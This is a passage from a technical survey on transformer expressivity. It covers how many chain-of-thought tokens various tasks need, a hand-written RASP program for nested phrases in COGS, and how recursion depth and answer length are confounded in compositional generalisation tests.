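Merrill and Sabharwal proved more generally that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by generating t tokens. A Turing machine with several tapes can use one as a stack and evaluate a formula of true and false values in a single sweep. A transformer can therefore evaluate the formula in a number of tokens proportional to its length, however deeply it is nested and whether it is a chain or a tree. The same holds for any centre embedding that can be resolved with a stack and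 without guessing.

Parsing context-free languages in general may take more than a linear number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, on an input of length n, an ordinary program can reproduce about n rounds of a decoder in roughly n² time. The fastest known methods for parsing an arbitrary context-free language take longer than n². So a proof that a linear number of tokens suffices for all such languages would also give a faster way to parse them.

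Polynomially many tokens are enough for parsing. Feng and colleagues showed that a decoder of constant size can carry out dynamic programming, a method that solves small subproblems first and reuses their answers. To parse a sentence, the decoder can record which stretches of words form phrases, starting with the shortest. It can then identify "the ball in the bottle" as a noun phrase because earlier tokens record that "the bottle" is one.

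The exact match with polynomial time depends on details that standard models lack. Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder uses average-hard attention, a mask that stops each position from attending to itself, and a form of layer normalisation that can rescale a chosen part of a vector. Li and colleagues avoid these details and use a constant number of bits per number, but they let the width grow with log n and allow a different network for each input length.

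A decoder with unlimited steps also needs a different stopping rule, because nobody can say in advance how long an arbitrary program will run. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that it writes until it produces a special token. Most proofs that such decoders can simulate every Turing machine assume hard attention. Jiang and colleagues extended the result to softmax attention, provided the network has relative position encodings, which depend on the distance between two positions. Without these encodings, their model can still simulate every Turing machine on inputs that repeat a single symbol, but it can't do so for all languages.

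This construction is very slow because the number of tokens it generates grows exponentially with the running time of the simulated machine (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*). The precision it needs is modest for such a long text, but still grows in proportion to the machine's running time.

### Rebuilding a tape from written tokens

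A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and a tape divided into cells. In each step it reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there, changes its state and moves the head by one cell. A decoder can append tokens but cannot overwrite them, so in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction each token records what changed in one step: the new state, the symbol written and the direction of the move.

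Suppose the head starts at cell 0. The machine writes "a" and moves right, writes "b" and moves right, then writes "c" and moves left. For the next step, the decoder needs the symbol under the head. It adds up the moves, +1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is at cell 1. It then finds the latest earlier step at which the head was at cell 1, which is the second, and reads "b" from that token. If the head has not visited the cell before, the cell still holds its original content. The last token gives the current state, and the feed-forward step looks up what the machine does next.

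Attention averages the moves to give h/i, where h is the cell and i is the current position. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the i by using layer normalisation to rescale the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) to length one, much as Yao and colleagues did for brackets. The dot product of two such vectors is exactly 1 if they represent the same cell and less than 1 otherwise. Another term in the attention score favours the most recent match.

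These products can differ by tiny amounts. For cells 100 and 101, the dot product is only about five billionths less than 1. Hard attention still picks the right cell, but softmax attention would give both almost the same weight unless the network multiplied the scores by an enormous factor. Sixteen-bit numbers could not represent the difference.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the problem by making the network larger instead of more precise. Their vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, with positions in binary. The decoder writes out the tape head's position at regular intervals, and successive layers add the moves made since then. The decoder finds the latest visit to a cell by binary search, one bit per layer. Depth and width therefore grow with the logarithm of the longest running time allowed, but the construction still works with softmax attention and 16-bit rounding for texts of up to about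 10³⁸ tokens.

They tested this account on Sudoku puzzles, training small models to imitate a search that makes nested guesses and backtracks. A model with six layers did badly on puzzles that needed close to 16,384 tokens, although its training included puzzles of that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while raising numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

Brösamle and Eckstein also studied models that periodically replace their text with a summary of the current state. Such a model needs room only for the machine's tape, not for its whole history. A twelve-layer model of this kind, trained on puzzles that took at most 4,096 tokens, solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, which each took between one million and nine million tokens. This seems to have been possible because the search needs the same amount of memory for every puzzle. A deeply nested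 formula may require more memory than a shallow one, so the result may not hold for nested formulas.

### The fewest tokens that will do

The results so far show how many tokens are enough, but a decoder might need fewer. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved lower limits on the number of tokens for decoders with the kind of hard attention that Hahn assumed. They extended Hahn's method of fixing a small share of the input, so that each token the decoder writes depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. Fixing those symbols too determines everything the decoder writes, including the answer. If it writes far fewer than n tokens, most of the input is still free to change.

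To compute parity correctly for every string of length n, the decoder must write a number of tokens at least proportional to n. With fewer, its answer would be wrong for some strings, as in Hahn's proof. Amiri and colleagues proved the same lower bound for the median of n numbers and for the middle digit of the product of two n-digit numbers. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network can take a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list of links. For any regular language, a decoder of this kind needs either no intermediate tokens or a number at least proportional to n.

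Trained models showed a similar limit. Amiri and colleagues taught models to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits while writing only every k-th running result. The models succeeded only when k was at most about three.

Blank tokens are a poor substitute for meaningful intermediate tokens. If the decoder writes only dots before its answer, the number of dots needed for parity grows faster than any fixed power of n. This is consistent with the earlier result that padding tokens give a single pass all of TC0, which includes parity, because that result assumes average-hard attention, which can count by averaging over many positions. A decoder with that kind of attention and log n bits per number might need no intermediate tokens for parity. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether training can produce any such shortcut.

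### Answer tokens and intermediate tokens

The decoder uses one round for each token it writes, whether or not the token is part of the answer. A one-token answer with no earlier output comes from a single pass. An answer of about log n tokens gains little over a single pass, because the argument based on trying all continuations also applies to answer tokens.

A logical form, meaning a formula that states the meaning of a sentence, can be much longer. One for "the ball in the bottle in the box" might be

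ball(x) and in(x, y) and bottle(y) and in(y, z) and box(z).

If every word, letter, bracket and comma is one token, this output takes 28 rounds, and each further "in the ..." adds twelve. The model therefore gets more rounds for deeper sentences even when it writes only the answer, so a test that asks for logical forms does not measure what a single pass can do.

Still, answer tokens are less useful than intermediate ones, because the task determines what they are. They help only if they contain results that later tokens need. In the logical form above they do, since after "in(y, z)" the decoder needs only the noun that belongs to z. The digits of a product help less. Amiri and colleagues trained a small model to multiply 12-digit binary numbers and write the product from the highest digit down. The product can have 24 digits, so the loop ran up to 24 times. The model got the digits at both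 ends right but did much worse in the middle, where each digit depends on many input digits. When small models wrote suitable intermediate steps, they succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 digits.

An explanation written after the truth value cannot help the model compute that value, because the model produces the first token of any output in a single pass.

### A decoder that gains nothing from the loop

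Some models get almost no benefit from feedback, however long their output. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied encoder-decoders with softmax attention, fixed-size floating-point numbers and no position encodings. They proved that such models can recognise the same languages with or without feedback. They also showed that a finite set of logical formulas, evaluated directly on the input, can determine the whole output sequence, so the feedback can be eliminated.

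Without position encodings or a mask, such an encoder can use only the number of times each token occurs, up to a limit set by rounding. In a tiny number format that Ahvonen and colleagues use as an illustration, 9 cannot be represented, so 8 + 1 rounds to 8, and adding more ones changes nothing.

For a given input, the decoder's next token depends on the last token and on which of a finite list of conditions have been true earlier in the output. One such condition is that the token "and" has occurred. Once a condition has been true, it counts from then on, so the number that count can only grow, and because the list is finite, it must eventually stop growing. After that, the next token depends only on the last one, so the output either ends or repeats a cycle in which no token appears twice. This model could not write out the orders of five cups for arbitrarily many shuffles, because it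 cannot keep track of which shuffle it has reached.

Combining an encoder with a decoder does not cause the cycles. Ahvonen and colleagues report that decoders without an encoder also end in cycles, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that their Turing-machine construction also works for encoder-decoders. Fixed precision alone does not cause the cycles either, since Li and colleagues can simulate circuits of any polynomial size with a constant number of bits per number. Lacking position encodings is also not enough to cause cycles, because Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder can work without position encodings. It finds its position by attending equally to everything before it, which gives the start of the text a weight of 1/i at position i, and it has enough precision to store that fraction.

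The loop needs some way to distinguish all the positions in a text, and the model that Ahvonen and colleagues studied has none. Telling n positions apart takes about log₂ n bits at each position, or only 20 bits for a text of a million tokens. Li and colleagues provide these bits through wider vectors with position encodings, and Merrill and Sabharwal through more precise numbers. Large language models have thousands of 16-bit numbers at each position, and usually position encodings too, so Ahvonen and colleagues' theorem is no reason to expect that they gain nothing from the loop.

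### Feeding back vectors instead of tokens

Each round of the decoder loop feeds back one token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Latent thought, as Xu and Sato use the term, feeds back vectors instead. It includes looped Transformers and Coconut, a method in which the decoder's final vector replaces a token's vector as the next input.

Xu and Sato proved that doing a whole level of operations in one round remains an advantage well beyond log n rounds. Let TCᵏ be the class defined like TC0 but with circuits whose depth grows like (log n)ᵏ. With (log n)ᵏ rounds and wide enough vectors, latent thought can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ. A decoder that writes (log n)ᵏ tokens can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, because a circuit can simulate it by trying all continuations for log n tokens at a time, using constant depth for each block.

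In experiments on arithmetic expressions, a looped Transformer reached 44% accuracy with two rounds and 99% with four. Models that wrote tokens stayed below 50% with up to 32 tokens and reached 83% with 64. These figures compare numbers of rounds, not amounts of computation. In each round, a looped model recomputes every position, while a decoder can store its earlier vectors and compute only one new position.

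Tokens have an advantage over vectors when a method relies on chance. A decoder can sample its intermediate tokens from the probabilities it computes, so it can run randomised algorithms. For example, it can estimate how many assignments of true and false satisfy a certain kind of formula by trying random ones. The latent models that Xu and Sato consider make random choices only for answer tokens. They cannot match decoders on all such problems if, as Xu and Sato assume, some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones. According to earlier work that Xu and Sato cite, a looped model can carry out any deterministic computation that a decoder can, in the same number of rounds. Evaluating a nested formula is deterministic, so in principle it never takes more rounds with vectors than with tokens.

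## A program that handles nested phrases without building a tree

The tasks in the proofs so far, such as evaluating formulas or tracking shuffled cups, are artificial. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses a task closer to language, in which a model translates English sentences into logical forms, including sentences nested more deeply than any in the training set. The Transformers that Kim and Linzen trained got almost none of the deeper sentences right. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) presents a hand-written program that gets nearly all of them right. The program uses only operations that a Transformer can carry out, contains no recursive grammar rule, and writes its answer through the decoder loop. It is therefore relevant to whether translating such sentences requires a tree, and whether it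 requires the loop.

### A programming language for attention

Bruns used RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) to describe what a Transformer computes without listing any weights. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions (0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences of the same length from them.

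An elementwise operation works on each position separately, like the feed-forward step of a layer. For example, it may add one to every number or look up every word in a table. Two other operations move information between positions, and together they act like an attention head. "Select" compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as "has the same token" or "is two places to the left". "Aggregate" then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. If every position selects itself and everything before it, aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20]. If every position selects exactly one other, "aggregate" copies the value from that position. RASP also has an operation that counts how many positions each position selected. With the condition "has the same token", it turns "hello" into [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

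RASP has no loops whose number of repetitions depends on the input, because a standard Transformer can't repeat its layers as often as an input requires. Tracing a program from input to output shows how many layers and attention heads it needs, since each "aggregate" takes one head in a layer above everything it depends on. The program does not determine how wide the network must be, because RASP allows any elementwise function, on the grounds that a wide enough feed-forward network can approximate practically any function. *Tracr* (2023), which compiles such programs into networks, therefore describes the match between RASP operations and the parts of a Transformer as rough.

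Weiss and colleagues tested the predicted sizes by training networks. Their program for reversing a string needs two layers, one to work out the length and one to fetch each token from the opposite end. Trained Transformers of that size averaged 99.9% accuracy, and those with one layer fewer averaged 23%. Their sorting program also needs two layers, but Transformers with a single layer still reached 99%. These seem to have relied on the small alphabet, which makes it possible to work out the sorted string by counting how often each letter occurs. A RASP program therefore shows that certain resources are enough for a task, but not that the task needs them.

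The original RASP describes an encoder. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) adapted it to decoders by letting each position select only itself and earlier ones. Bruns combines the two. Operations on the input sentence may select positions in both directions, and a decoder loop produces the output by taking the value at the last position as the next token.

### Tags, patterns and masks

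The program first uses a lookup table to replace words with their classes. The classes include determiners ("a" and "the"), prepositions, common nouns, names and about a dozen types of verb. Some verbs belong to several types. "Liked", for example, can take an object ("a girl liked the raisin"), appear in the passive or introduce a clause ("liked that the dog saw the mouse"). The program therefore keeps five sequences of classes side by side.

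It then compares the tags with 19 flat patterns, such as "noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase". In these patterns a noun phrase is either a name or a determiner with a common noun. The matching pattern determines each noun's role in the logical form, such as agent (who acts), theme (what the action affects) or recipient. In "a boy painted the girl", the agent comes first and the theme second. "The girl was painted by a boy" matches another pattern, which puts the theme first. Two further patterns cover "Ella sold a car to the customer" and "Ella sold a customer a car", where the theme and recipient appear in opposite orders.

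None of the 19 patterns contains a nested phrase, although the grammar behind the sentences has two recursive rules. A noun phrase can continue with a preposition and another noun phrase, and some verbs take "that" followed by a whole sentence. A parser with the first rule would combine "the ball in the bottle" into one noun phrase and then treat it like "the ball". Bruns's program finds the nouns that belong to a verb without ever combining phrases, by masking every noun phrase that comes straight after "in", "on" or "beside". This takes only a few RASP operations. For the phrase "in the bottle", the position of "bottle" selects the position two places to its left, which holds a preposition. "To" and "by" have separate tags, so "to the customer" is not masked.

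The program handles embedded clauses in a similar way. In "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", it works on one clause at a time and masks the rest, so that each clause fits a flat pattern. It writes each clause's part of the logical form before moving to the next.

Bruns chose the patterns using grammar coverage, the share of a grammar's rules that a set of sentences uses. Nineteen sentences, one for each pattern, use 92% of the rules. Adding one sentence with a prepositional phrase and one with an embedded clause raises coverage to 100%. Since the training set contains sentences of all these kinds, Bruns considers the patterns learnable from it. But coverage only shows that the necessary examples are present, and Bruns points out that the measure assumes the learner has the recursive rules. A learner without them may need to see a prepositional phrase in every position where one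 can occur.

### One sentence, token by token

The sentence "John saw the ball in the bottle in the box on the floor" is almost identical to one of Kim and Linzen's examples. It has three nested prepositional phrases. Their training sentences have at most two, and their deeper test sentences have three to twelve. The program numbers the words from zero:

John₀ saw₁ the₂ ball₃ in₄ the₅ bottle₆ in₇ the₈ box₉ on₁₀ the₁₁ floor₁₂

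"Bottle", "box" and "floor" each follow a preposition, so the program masks them. This leaves "John saw the ball", which fits the pattern with a transitive verb between two noun phrases, so John is the agent and the ball is the theme. These steps depend only on the input sentence, so the result is the same in every round of the loop.

The program then writes the logical form, shown below in the format of ReCOGS_pos, a version of the test from *ReCOGS* (2023). *ReCOGS* changed details of the original notation that had strongly affected scores. An asterisk stands for "the", the numbers are word positions, and "nmod" marks a noun's modifier.

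| Rounds | Tokens written | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | John ( 0 ) ; | First noun |
| 6–11 | * ball ( 3 ) ; | Second noun |
| 12–17 | * bottle ( 6 ) ; | Third noun |
| 18–23 | * box ( 9 ) ; | Fourth noun |
| 24–29 | * floor ( 12 ) ; | Fifth noun |
| 30–34 | see ( 1 ) AND | The verb, in its basic form |
| 35–41 | agent ( 1 , 0 ) AND | First unmasked noun |
| 42–48 | theme ( 1 , 3 ) AND | Second unmasked noun |
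| 49–55 | nmod . in ( 3 , 6 ) AND | First preposition |
| 56–62 | nmod . in ( 6 , 9 ) AND | Second preposition |
| 63–68 | nmod . on ( 9 , 12 ) | Third preposition |

In each round, the program counts what it has already written to decide what comes next. While the output has fewer nouns and verbs than the input, the program keeps listing them. It then writes the verb's links to its nouns, followed by the links between nouns. Each noun or verb entry has five tokens, leaving aside the asterisk, so the program divides the number of tokens by five and uses the remainder to tell whether a word, a bracket, a number or a separator comes next. Bruns notes that counting the tokens since the last separator would also work. That would suit a network better, since the numbers stay small however long the output gets.

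The program handles the nested phrases with a single rule. If the output contains k links between nouns, the program goes to preposition number k + 1, at position p. The noun on the left is at p − 1. The noun on the right is at p + 1 if it is a name, and at p + 2 if a determiner comes first. The prepositions at positions 4, 7 and 10 give the pairs (3, 6), (6, 9) and (9, 12). The program stops once there are as many links as prepositions. Every further "in the ..." adds thirteen rounds but no new rule, so a sentence with twelve prepositional phrases would take 185 rounds.

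The mask also works when the nested phrases come before the verb. In "a girl on the stool on the table drew a frog", it hides the stool and the table. This leaves "a girl drew a frog", so the girl is the agent even though the table is next to the verb.

### Scores and limits

Bruns wrote a second version for the original COGS notation, with the same encoder but a different decoder. Each row of the table covers 1,000 sentences, except for the ordinary test set, which has 3,000.

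| Test sentences | ReCOGS_pos | COGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 100% | 99.97% |
| Deeper prepositional phrases | 100% | 98.4% |
| Deeper embedded clauses | 100% | 99.9% |
| Modifiers moved from the object to the subject | 92.2% | 100% |

A COGS output counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer token for token. The order of the parts and the choice of numbers don't affect ReCOGS_pos scores, but the program's output also matched token for token there on both kinds of deeper nesting.

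The few failures seem to have little to do with depth. On the 21,000 COGS sentences that test generalisation, the program made 24 errors, 16 of them on deeper prepositional phrases. Two nouns are missing from the main training file, and Bruns treated them as unknown words in this version. They affect 22 sentences, so they probably account for most of the errors. Sentences with deeper phrases have more nouns, so they are more likely to contain one of the two. Bruns attributes the 92.2% score to a mistake made under a two-week deadline. The second version's 100% score on the same kind of sentence supports that explanation.

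Bruns knew the grammar and wrote the rules by hand, so these scores are not evidence about learning. Small Transformers trained on ReCOGS_pos got only 40% of the deeper prepositional phrases and 52% of the deeper clauses right. The program is also given its vocabulary and word classes, and it halts on most sentences outside the grammar. The RASP interpreter and the way the program encodes positions limit sentence length, though Bruns describes the encoding as simple to extend. The tests confirm that the program works up to depth twelve, and the argument that it works at greater depths is based on the form of its rules.

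Bruns also did not produce actual weights or work out how many heads and layers the program would need, though Weiss and colleagues worked out those numbers for theirs. The program is good evidence that suitable weights exist for sentences of this length, but it does not show how large the network would have to be.

### Whether these sentences require a tree

Bruns presents the result as contrary to Kim and Linzen, who had suggested that tree-structured models "may provide a better inductive bias" for the structural parts of the test. An inductive bias is a built-in tendency to learn some rules rather than others, so their suggestion is about which models are likely to learn a rule that extends to new depths. Because the program learned nothing, it cannot contradict that suggestion, but it does disprove the stronger claim that a system must build a tree to get these sentences right.

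The title of *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) comes close to that stronger claim. The paper defines compositional generalisation as working out the meaning of new sentences by compositional principles. A supporter of the claim could therefore argue that Bruns's program gets the right answers without generalising compositionally, because it never works out the meaning of "the ball in the bottle" as a unit. If so, a high score on COGS does not demonstrate compositional generalisation, since the test checks only the final logical form.

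The program doesn't need a tree because both kinds of deeper nesting in COGS are tail recursion. The three links between nouns describe the nesting completely, although the program never forms a phrase larger than "the floor". Modified subjects are centre-embedded, because "the stool" and "the table" come between "the girl" and its verb. But the program only ever has to remember one subject noun until it reaches the verb, however long the chain between them, so fixed memory is enough.

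Evidence about learning has to come from trained models. Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2023), in *Compositional Generalization without Trees using Multiset Tagging and Latent Permutations*, trained a model with no built-in tree structure. It first predicts which output tokens each input word contributes and how many of each. For example, in "the girl slept", "girl" contributes two copies of its variable, one for the girl and one for the sleeper. The model then puts all these tokens in order. A network scores how well each token would follow every other token, and a solver looks for the order that uses every token once and has the highest total score.

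On COGS, this model got 85% of the deeper prepositional phrases and 79% of the deeper clauses exactly right, averaged over ten training runs. According to Lindemann and colleagues, all earlier methods with high accuracy on these sentences had used trees. When the order of the parts of the formula is ignored, the model scores 91% and 82%, while two tree-based parsers score 97% or more on both kinds of nesting. Trees therefore seem to help with learning, as Kim and Linzen suggested, but do not seem to be necessary. However, the model starts from RoBERTa, a Transformer already trained on a large amount of text, and Lindemann and colleagues do not rule out that RoBERTa represents something like trees internally.

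### Whether they require the loop

Bruns accurately describes the program as using the decoder loop to handle recursion. But the task may not need the loop, just as sorting did not need a second layer. One way to find out is to check what each round uses from earlier ones.

To write "nmod . in ( 6 , 9 )", the program needs to know only that the output already contains exactly one link. It does not use the numbers in that link, so the second link would still be correct if the first had come out as "nmod . in ( 99 , 99 )". The loop in Bruns's program keeps track of the place in a list but carries no intermediate results. With the five cups, each new order depends on the one written before it, so a single wrong order would make all the later ones wrong.

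A single pass could therefore label all the links at once. Each preposition's position selects the next word to check whether it is a determiner, then computes the positions of the two nouns by the rule above. Positions 4, 7 and 10 get the pairs (3, 6), (6, 9) and (9, 12) at the same time. Once the words have tags, this takes one attention step and one feed-forward step, however long the chain is. The verb's own nouns need no loop either, since the program already finds the mask and the pattern in the encoder. In a chain of embedded clauses, each verb that takes a clause links to the next verb in the sentence. A single pass can number the verbs by counting, and then link verb k to verb k + 1.

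A single pass over the sentence cannot output the whole logical form, because the sentence provides 13 positions and the logical form has 68 tokens. The loop adds the missing positions, but blank padding tokens could also do so, at least in theory. If 68 blank tokens followed the sentence, the model could compute one output token at each. For example, the list of nouns and verbs takes up the first 34 positions and every later entry takes seven, so position 63 begins the fifth of those entries and must contain "nmod . on". This calculation uses only counting, comparison and division, which are all in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal's result on padding therefore implies that some average-hard-attention Transformer can do it in a single pass.

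The model of Lindemann and colleagues is a practical example, because it never feeds output tokens back in. Its tagging stage, a single pass through a Transformer followed by a small network, predicted the right collection of output tokens for 99% of the sentences with deeper prepositional phrases and 97% of those with deeper clauses. This stage predicts that "girl" contributes two variables, but the ordering stage determines which brackets they go in, so these figures do not show that the tagging stage found the links. The final scores of 85% and 79% better measure how often the model connected everything correctly.

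T5-base, a pretrained Transformer that writes its output token by token, got 18% and 13% of the same sentences right. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the decoder loop, because the two models differ in many other ways. For example, the ordering stage uses a solver that repeatedly adjusts its solution, so the whole model takes more sequential steps than its Transformer does. Still, the results show that a trained model can reach high accuracy on deeper nesting without the decoder loop, and that having the loop does not guarantee high accuracy.

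### Where neighbouring words are not enough

Bruns's rule for links would fail on centre-embedded clauses. In "the mouse the cat the dog chased bit ran", only "chased" stands next to its subject. The noun nearest to "bit" is "dog", but its subject is "cat". Masking does not help directly, because every noun is the subject of some verb. A program could match "the dog chased", mask it, and then match "the cat bit", but this takes one step for each level of nesting, and each step depends on the one before.

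Counting depth avoids this problem, as it does for brackets. If every noun in the example counts as an opening bracket and every verb as a closing one, the subject of a verb is the most recent noun at the same depth. Weiss and colleagues wrote a RASP program that determines, after each symbol, whether a string of brackets is balanced, unfinished or already wrong. The program needs the same number of heads and layers however many types of bracket there are. Hahn's limit does not apply, because "aggregate" can average over many positions. For two types of bracket, they had to add an operation to RASP that selects the best match. Four Transformers of the predicted size, with three layers, were trained, and the best reached 99.85% accuracy.

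In principle, then, a single pass can also label the links in centre-embedded clauses without a tree or a loop. The word classes would have to be more specific than Bruns's, because a "common noun" tag does not distinguish subjects from objects. In "the mouse the cat chased ate the cheese", "cheese" is an object with no later verb to match, so it must not count as an opening bracket, unlike the subjects "mouse" and "cat".

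Branching makes the links harder to find. In "the key in the drawer for the safe", both prepositional phrases describe the key, so the structure is a small tree and "safe" links to "key" rather than to the nearer noun, "drawer". Kim and Linzen's grammar avoids this problem by always attaching a prepositional phrase to the nearest noun. In ordinary English, a phrase may have several possible attachments, and the right one can depend on what the words mean and how the other phrases attach. Jerad and colleagues' parsing method can recognise sentences with such choices, but it uses repeated layers and a lot of padding.

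If brackets determine the structure, as in a formula of true and false values, a single pass can again find the links by counting. Evaluating the formula may require the loop, however, because the result of each operation depends on the values of the operations nested inside it. In the COGS sentences, no link depends on another in this way.

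## Separating recursion depth from length in tests

A single pass can in principle find every link in a COGS sentence, however deep the nesting, but the Transformers that Kim and Linzen trained got almost none of the sentences nested more deeply than those in training right. These sentences were also longer than the training sentences, required longer answers and used numbers that the models had rarely or never seen. Later experiments changed some of these other factors while keeping depth the same, and scores rose a great deal but remained below the same models' scores on familiar depths.

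### The depth tests in COGS

Kim and Linzen used a grammar to generate 24,000 training sentences with their logical forms, and added 155 further examples, most of them single words. They tested the trained models on 21 kinds of new sentence, 1,000 of each. Eighteen kinds put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it had not occurred before, such as "hedgehog" as an object when the training set had it only as a subject. The other three kinds had new structures: one moved a modified noun phrase to an unfamiliar position, and two tested recursion depth.

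| Kind of nesting | Depth two, as in training | Depth three, as in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor |
| Clauses | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced |

The tests run from depth three to depth twelve, and an answer must match the expected logical form token for token.

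The Transformers had two encoder and two decoder layers. They got at least 96% of ordinary test sentences right, 35% across the 21 new kinds, and close to 0% on both depth tests. Since few people could follow twelve levels of nesting, Kim and Linzen also looked at depths three to five, which people can understand in experiments and which occur in real texts. The Transformers scored zero there too. Making the Transformer five times as large did not help. The few successes among all the networks Kim and Linzen trained were on prepositional phrases at depth three, the smallest step beyond training.

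### What grows along with depth

Increasing recursion depth also lengthens the answer. In sentences of the form "John saw the ball in the bottle in the box ...", each further "in the ..." adds 23 tokens to the answer in COGS notation, where a variable such as x_3 takes up three tokens.

| Depth | Words in the sentence | Highest variable number | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 31 |
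| 2 | 10 | 9 | 77 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 | 100 |
| 5 | 19 | 18 | 146 |
| 6 | 22 | 21 | 169 |
| 12 | 40 | 39 | 307 |

The longest answer in the training set has 153 tokens. The answers to these sentences stay within that length up to depth five and exceed it at depth six. But even at depths seen in training, Kim and Linzen's Transformer got only 13% of ordinary test sentences right when their answers had more than 95 tokens.

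The scoring rule makes long answers harder even for a model that has no trouble with depth. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will write 46% of 77-token answers perfectly, but only 5% of 307-token answers.

Deeper sentences are also longer, and COGS names each variable in its formulas after the position of a word, so a long enough sentence needs numbers that no training example contains. A network starts with random vectors for all its tokens, and training never adjusts the vectors of tokens that are missing from the training data. Many models also learn a separate vector for each position in the text, so positions beyond the end of the longest training example have untrained vectors too. Wu, Manning and Potts raise both problems in *ReCOGS*, and point out that consistently renaming the variables in a formula doesn't change its meaning.

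Kim and Linzen had judged unfamiliar numbers a minor cause of the errors. Only 0.5% of the wrong answers on the depth tests had the right structure and the wrong numbers. In 90.3% of the errors the model ended its answer too early, and in 3% it ran on for more than 1,000 tokens. But an answer that stops early cannot have the right structure, so it isn't counted in the 0.5%, even if the next thing the model had to write was an unfamiliar number.

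Their other argument was that a recurrent network got 68% of the long answers right on the ordinary test set and only 2% of the deeper prepositional phrases. This suggests that something besides length affects accuracy, but the two sets also differ in length. Ordinary test sentences come from the same grammar and probabilities as the training set, whereas answers in the generalisation tests are up to 480 tokens long.

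### Joining sentences to add length without depth

To give models long examples with shallow nesting, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end. The combined logical form is one long conjunction, and the variable numbers in each later part increase by the count of words before it. If "a cat smiled" follows five other words, for instance, the variable for "cat" changes from x_1 to x_6. The joined text is nested no more deeply than its parts.

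Wu and colleagues trained small Transformers and recurrent networks from scratch, with 20 runs of each. Without joined examples, the Transformers got 8.4% of the deeper prepositional phrases and 0.4% of the deeper clauses right, and the recurrent networks got 4.1% and 0.2%. They then added 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,072 joined examples, equal to between 1% and 13% of the original training set. Scores on the deeper sentences rose steeply for both kinds of network, far exceeding earlier published results. The best earlier results in their comparison, 35% on prepositional phrases and 25% on clauses, came from a model designed for such tasks.

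The joined examples never go deeper than two levels, so the models cannot have learned from them what a third level looks like. Wu and colleagues conclude that the failure on nested clauses came largely from a lack of long training sequences. This seems right for the near-zero scores. The experiment does not show which effect of length was responsible, because joined examples train the models on later positions, higher numbers and later stopping points all at once.

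Two comparisons narrow this down a little. T5, which represents the distance between two tokens rather than their absolute positions, still scored only 9% on prepositional phrases and 0% on clauses in the results that *ReCOGS* lists. Untrained position vectors therefore cannot be the whole explanation. In a notation without variables, T5 reached 24% and 32%, according to Yao and Koller (2024), in *Simple and effective data augmentation for compositional generalization*. "A girl in a house sneezed" there becomes

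sneeze (agent = girl (nmod.in = house)).

This removes the numbers but also makes answers shorter, so the gain could come from either change. Wu and colleagues object that the notation loses part of the meaning. The formula for "A zebra needs to walk" mentions a zebra twice without linking the two mentions, so it would also be true if one zebra needed another zebra to walk.

Wu and colleagues built their findings into a revised test, also called ReCOGS. Its training set includes 15,360 joined examples. The test drops the "x" and the underscore from variable names and replaces position numbers with random ones, in five versions of each example. Scoring accepts any consistent renaming of the variables and any order of the parts. ReCOGS_pos, the variant Bruns used for the hand-written program, makes the same changes except that the numbers still match word positions. Models did better on ReCOGS_pos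 than on ReCOGS, so position numbers help a model that has seen them in training, presumably because it can get each number from the word's position.

Length does not fully explain the failures on deep sentences, because they persist in models trained on joined examples. The 20 small Transformers that Bruns trained on ReCOGS_pos averaged 40.2% on deeper prepositional phrases and 52.4% on deeper clauses, compared with close to 100% on ordinary sentences. These are large improvements on 8.4% and 0.4%, but the more lenient scoring and simpler notation also contributed to them.

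Depth is the obvious explanation for the remaining errors, but joined examples are an imperfect substitute for long sentences. Every link in a joined example stays within one of its parts, so a network could learn to process each part separately. A sentence with ten nested phrases can't be split this way. A pooled score for depths three to twelve also hides how accuracy changes with depth, which would be the most helpful evidence. If depth itself is the obstacle, accuracy should drop sharply between depths two and three, whereas an effect of length should appear gradually.

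### Answers that the model does not have to write out

Another way to remove answer length as a factor is to have the model label the words of the sentence. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) turned COGS into such a task. For each word, an encoder predicts five tags, including the word's parent (the word it depends on) and its relation to that parent. A fixed procedure then assembles the logical form from the tags. The model cannot stop too early because the number of tags depends only on the number of words. It also never uses its own output as input.

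| Model | Deeper prepositional phrases | Deeper clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the logical form, absolute positions | 0.3% | 0% |
| Tags words, absolute positions | 13.8% | 0% |
| Tags words, relative positions, finds parents by attention | 68.1% | 23.3% |

All three models have two layers per stack. The top two rows differ mainly in the form of the answer, and the gain between them is modest. The third model's much larger gain came from combining relative positions with a different way of finding the parent. The second model had to output the parent's absolute position, which is a new number for words late in a long sentence. The third uses an attention weight to indicate the parent, which works the same way at any position.

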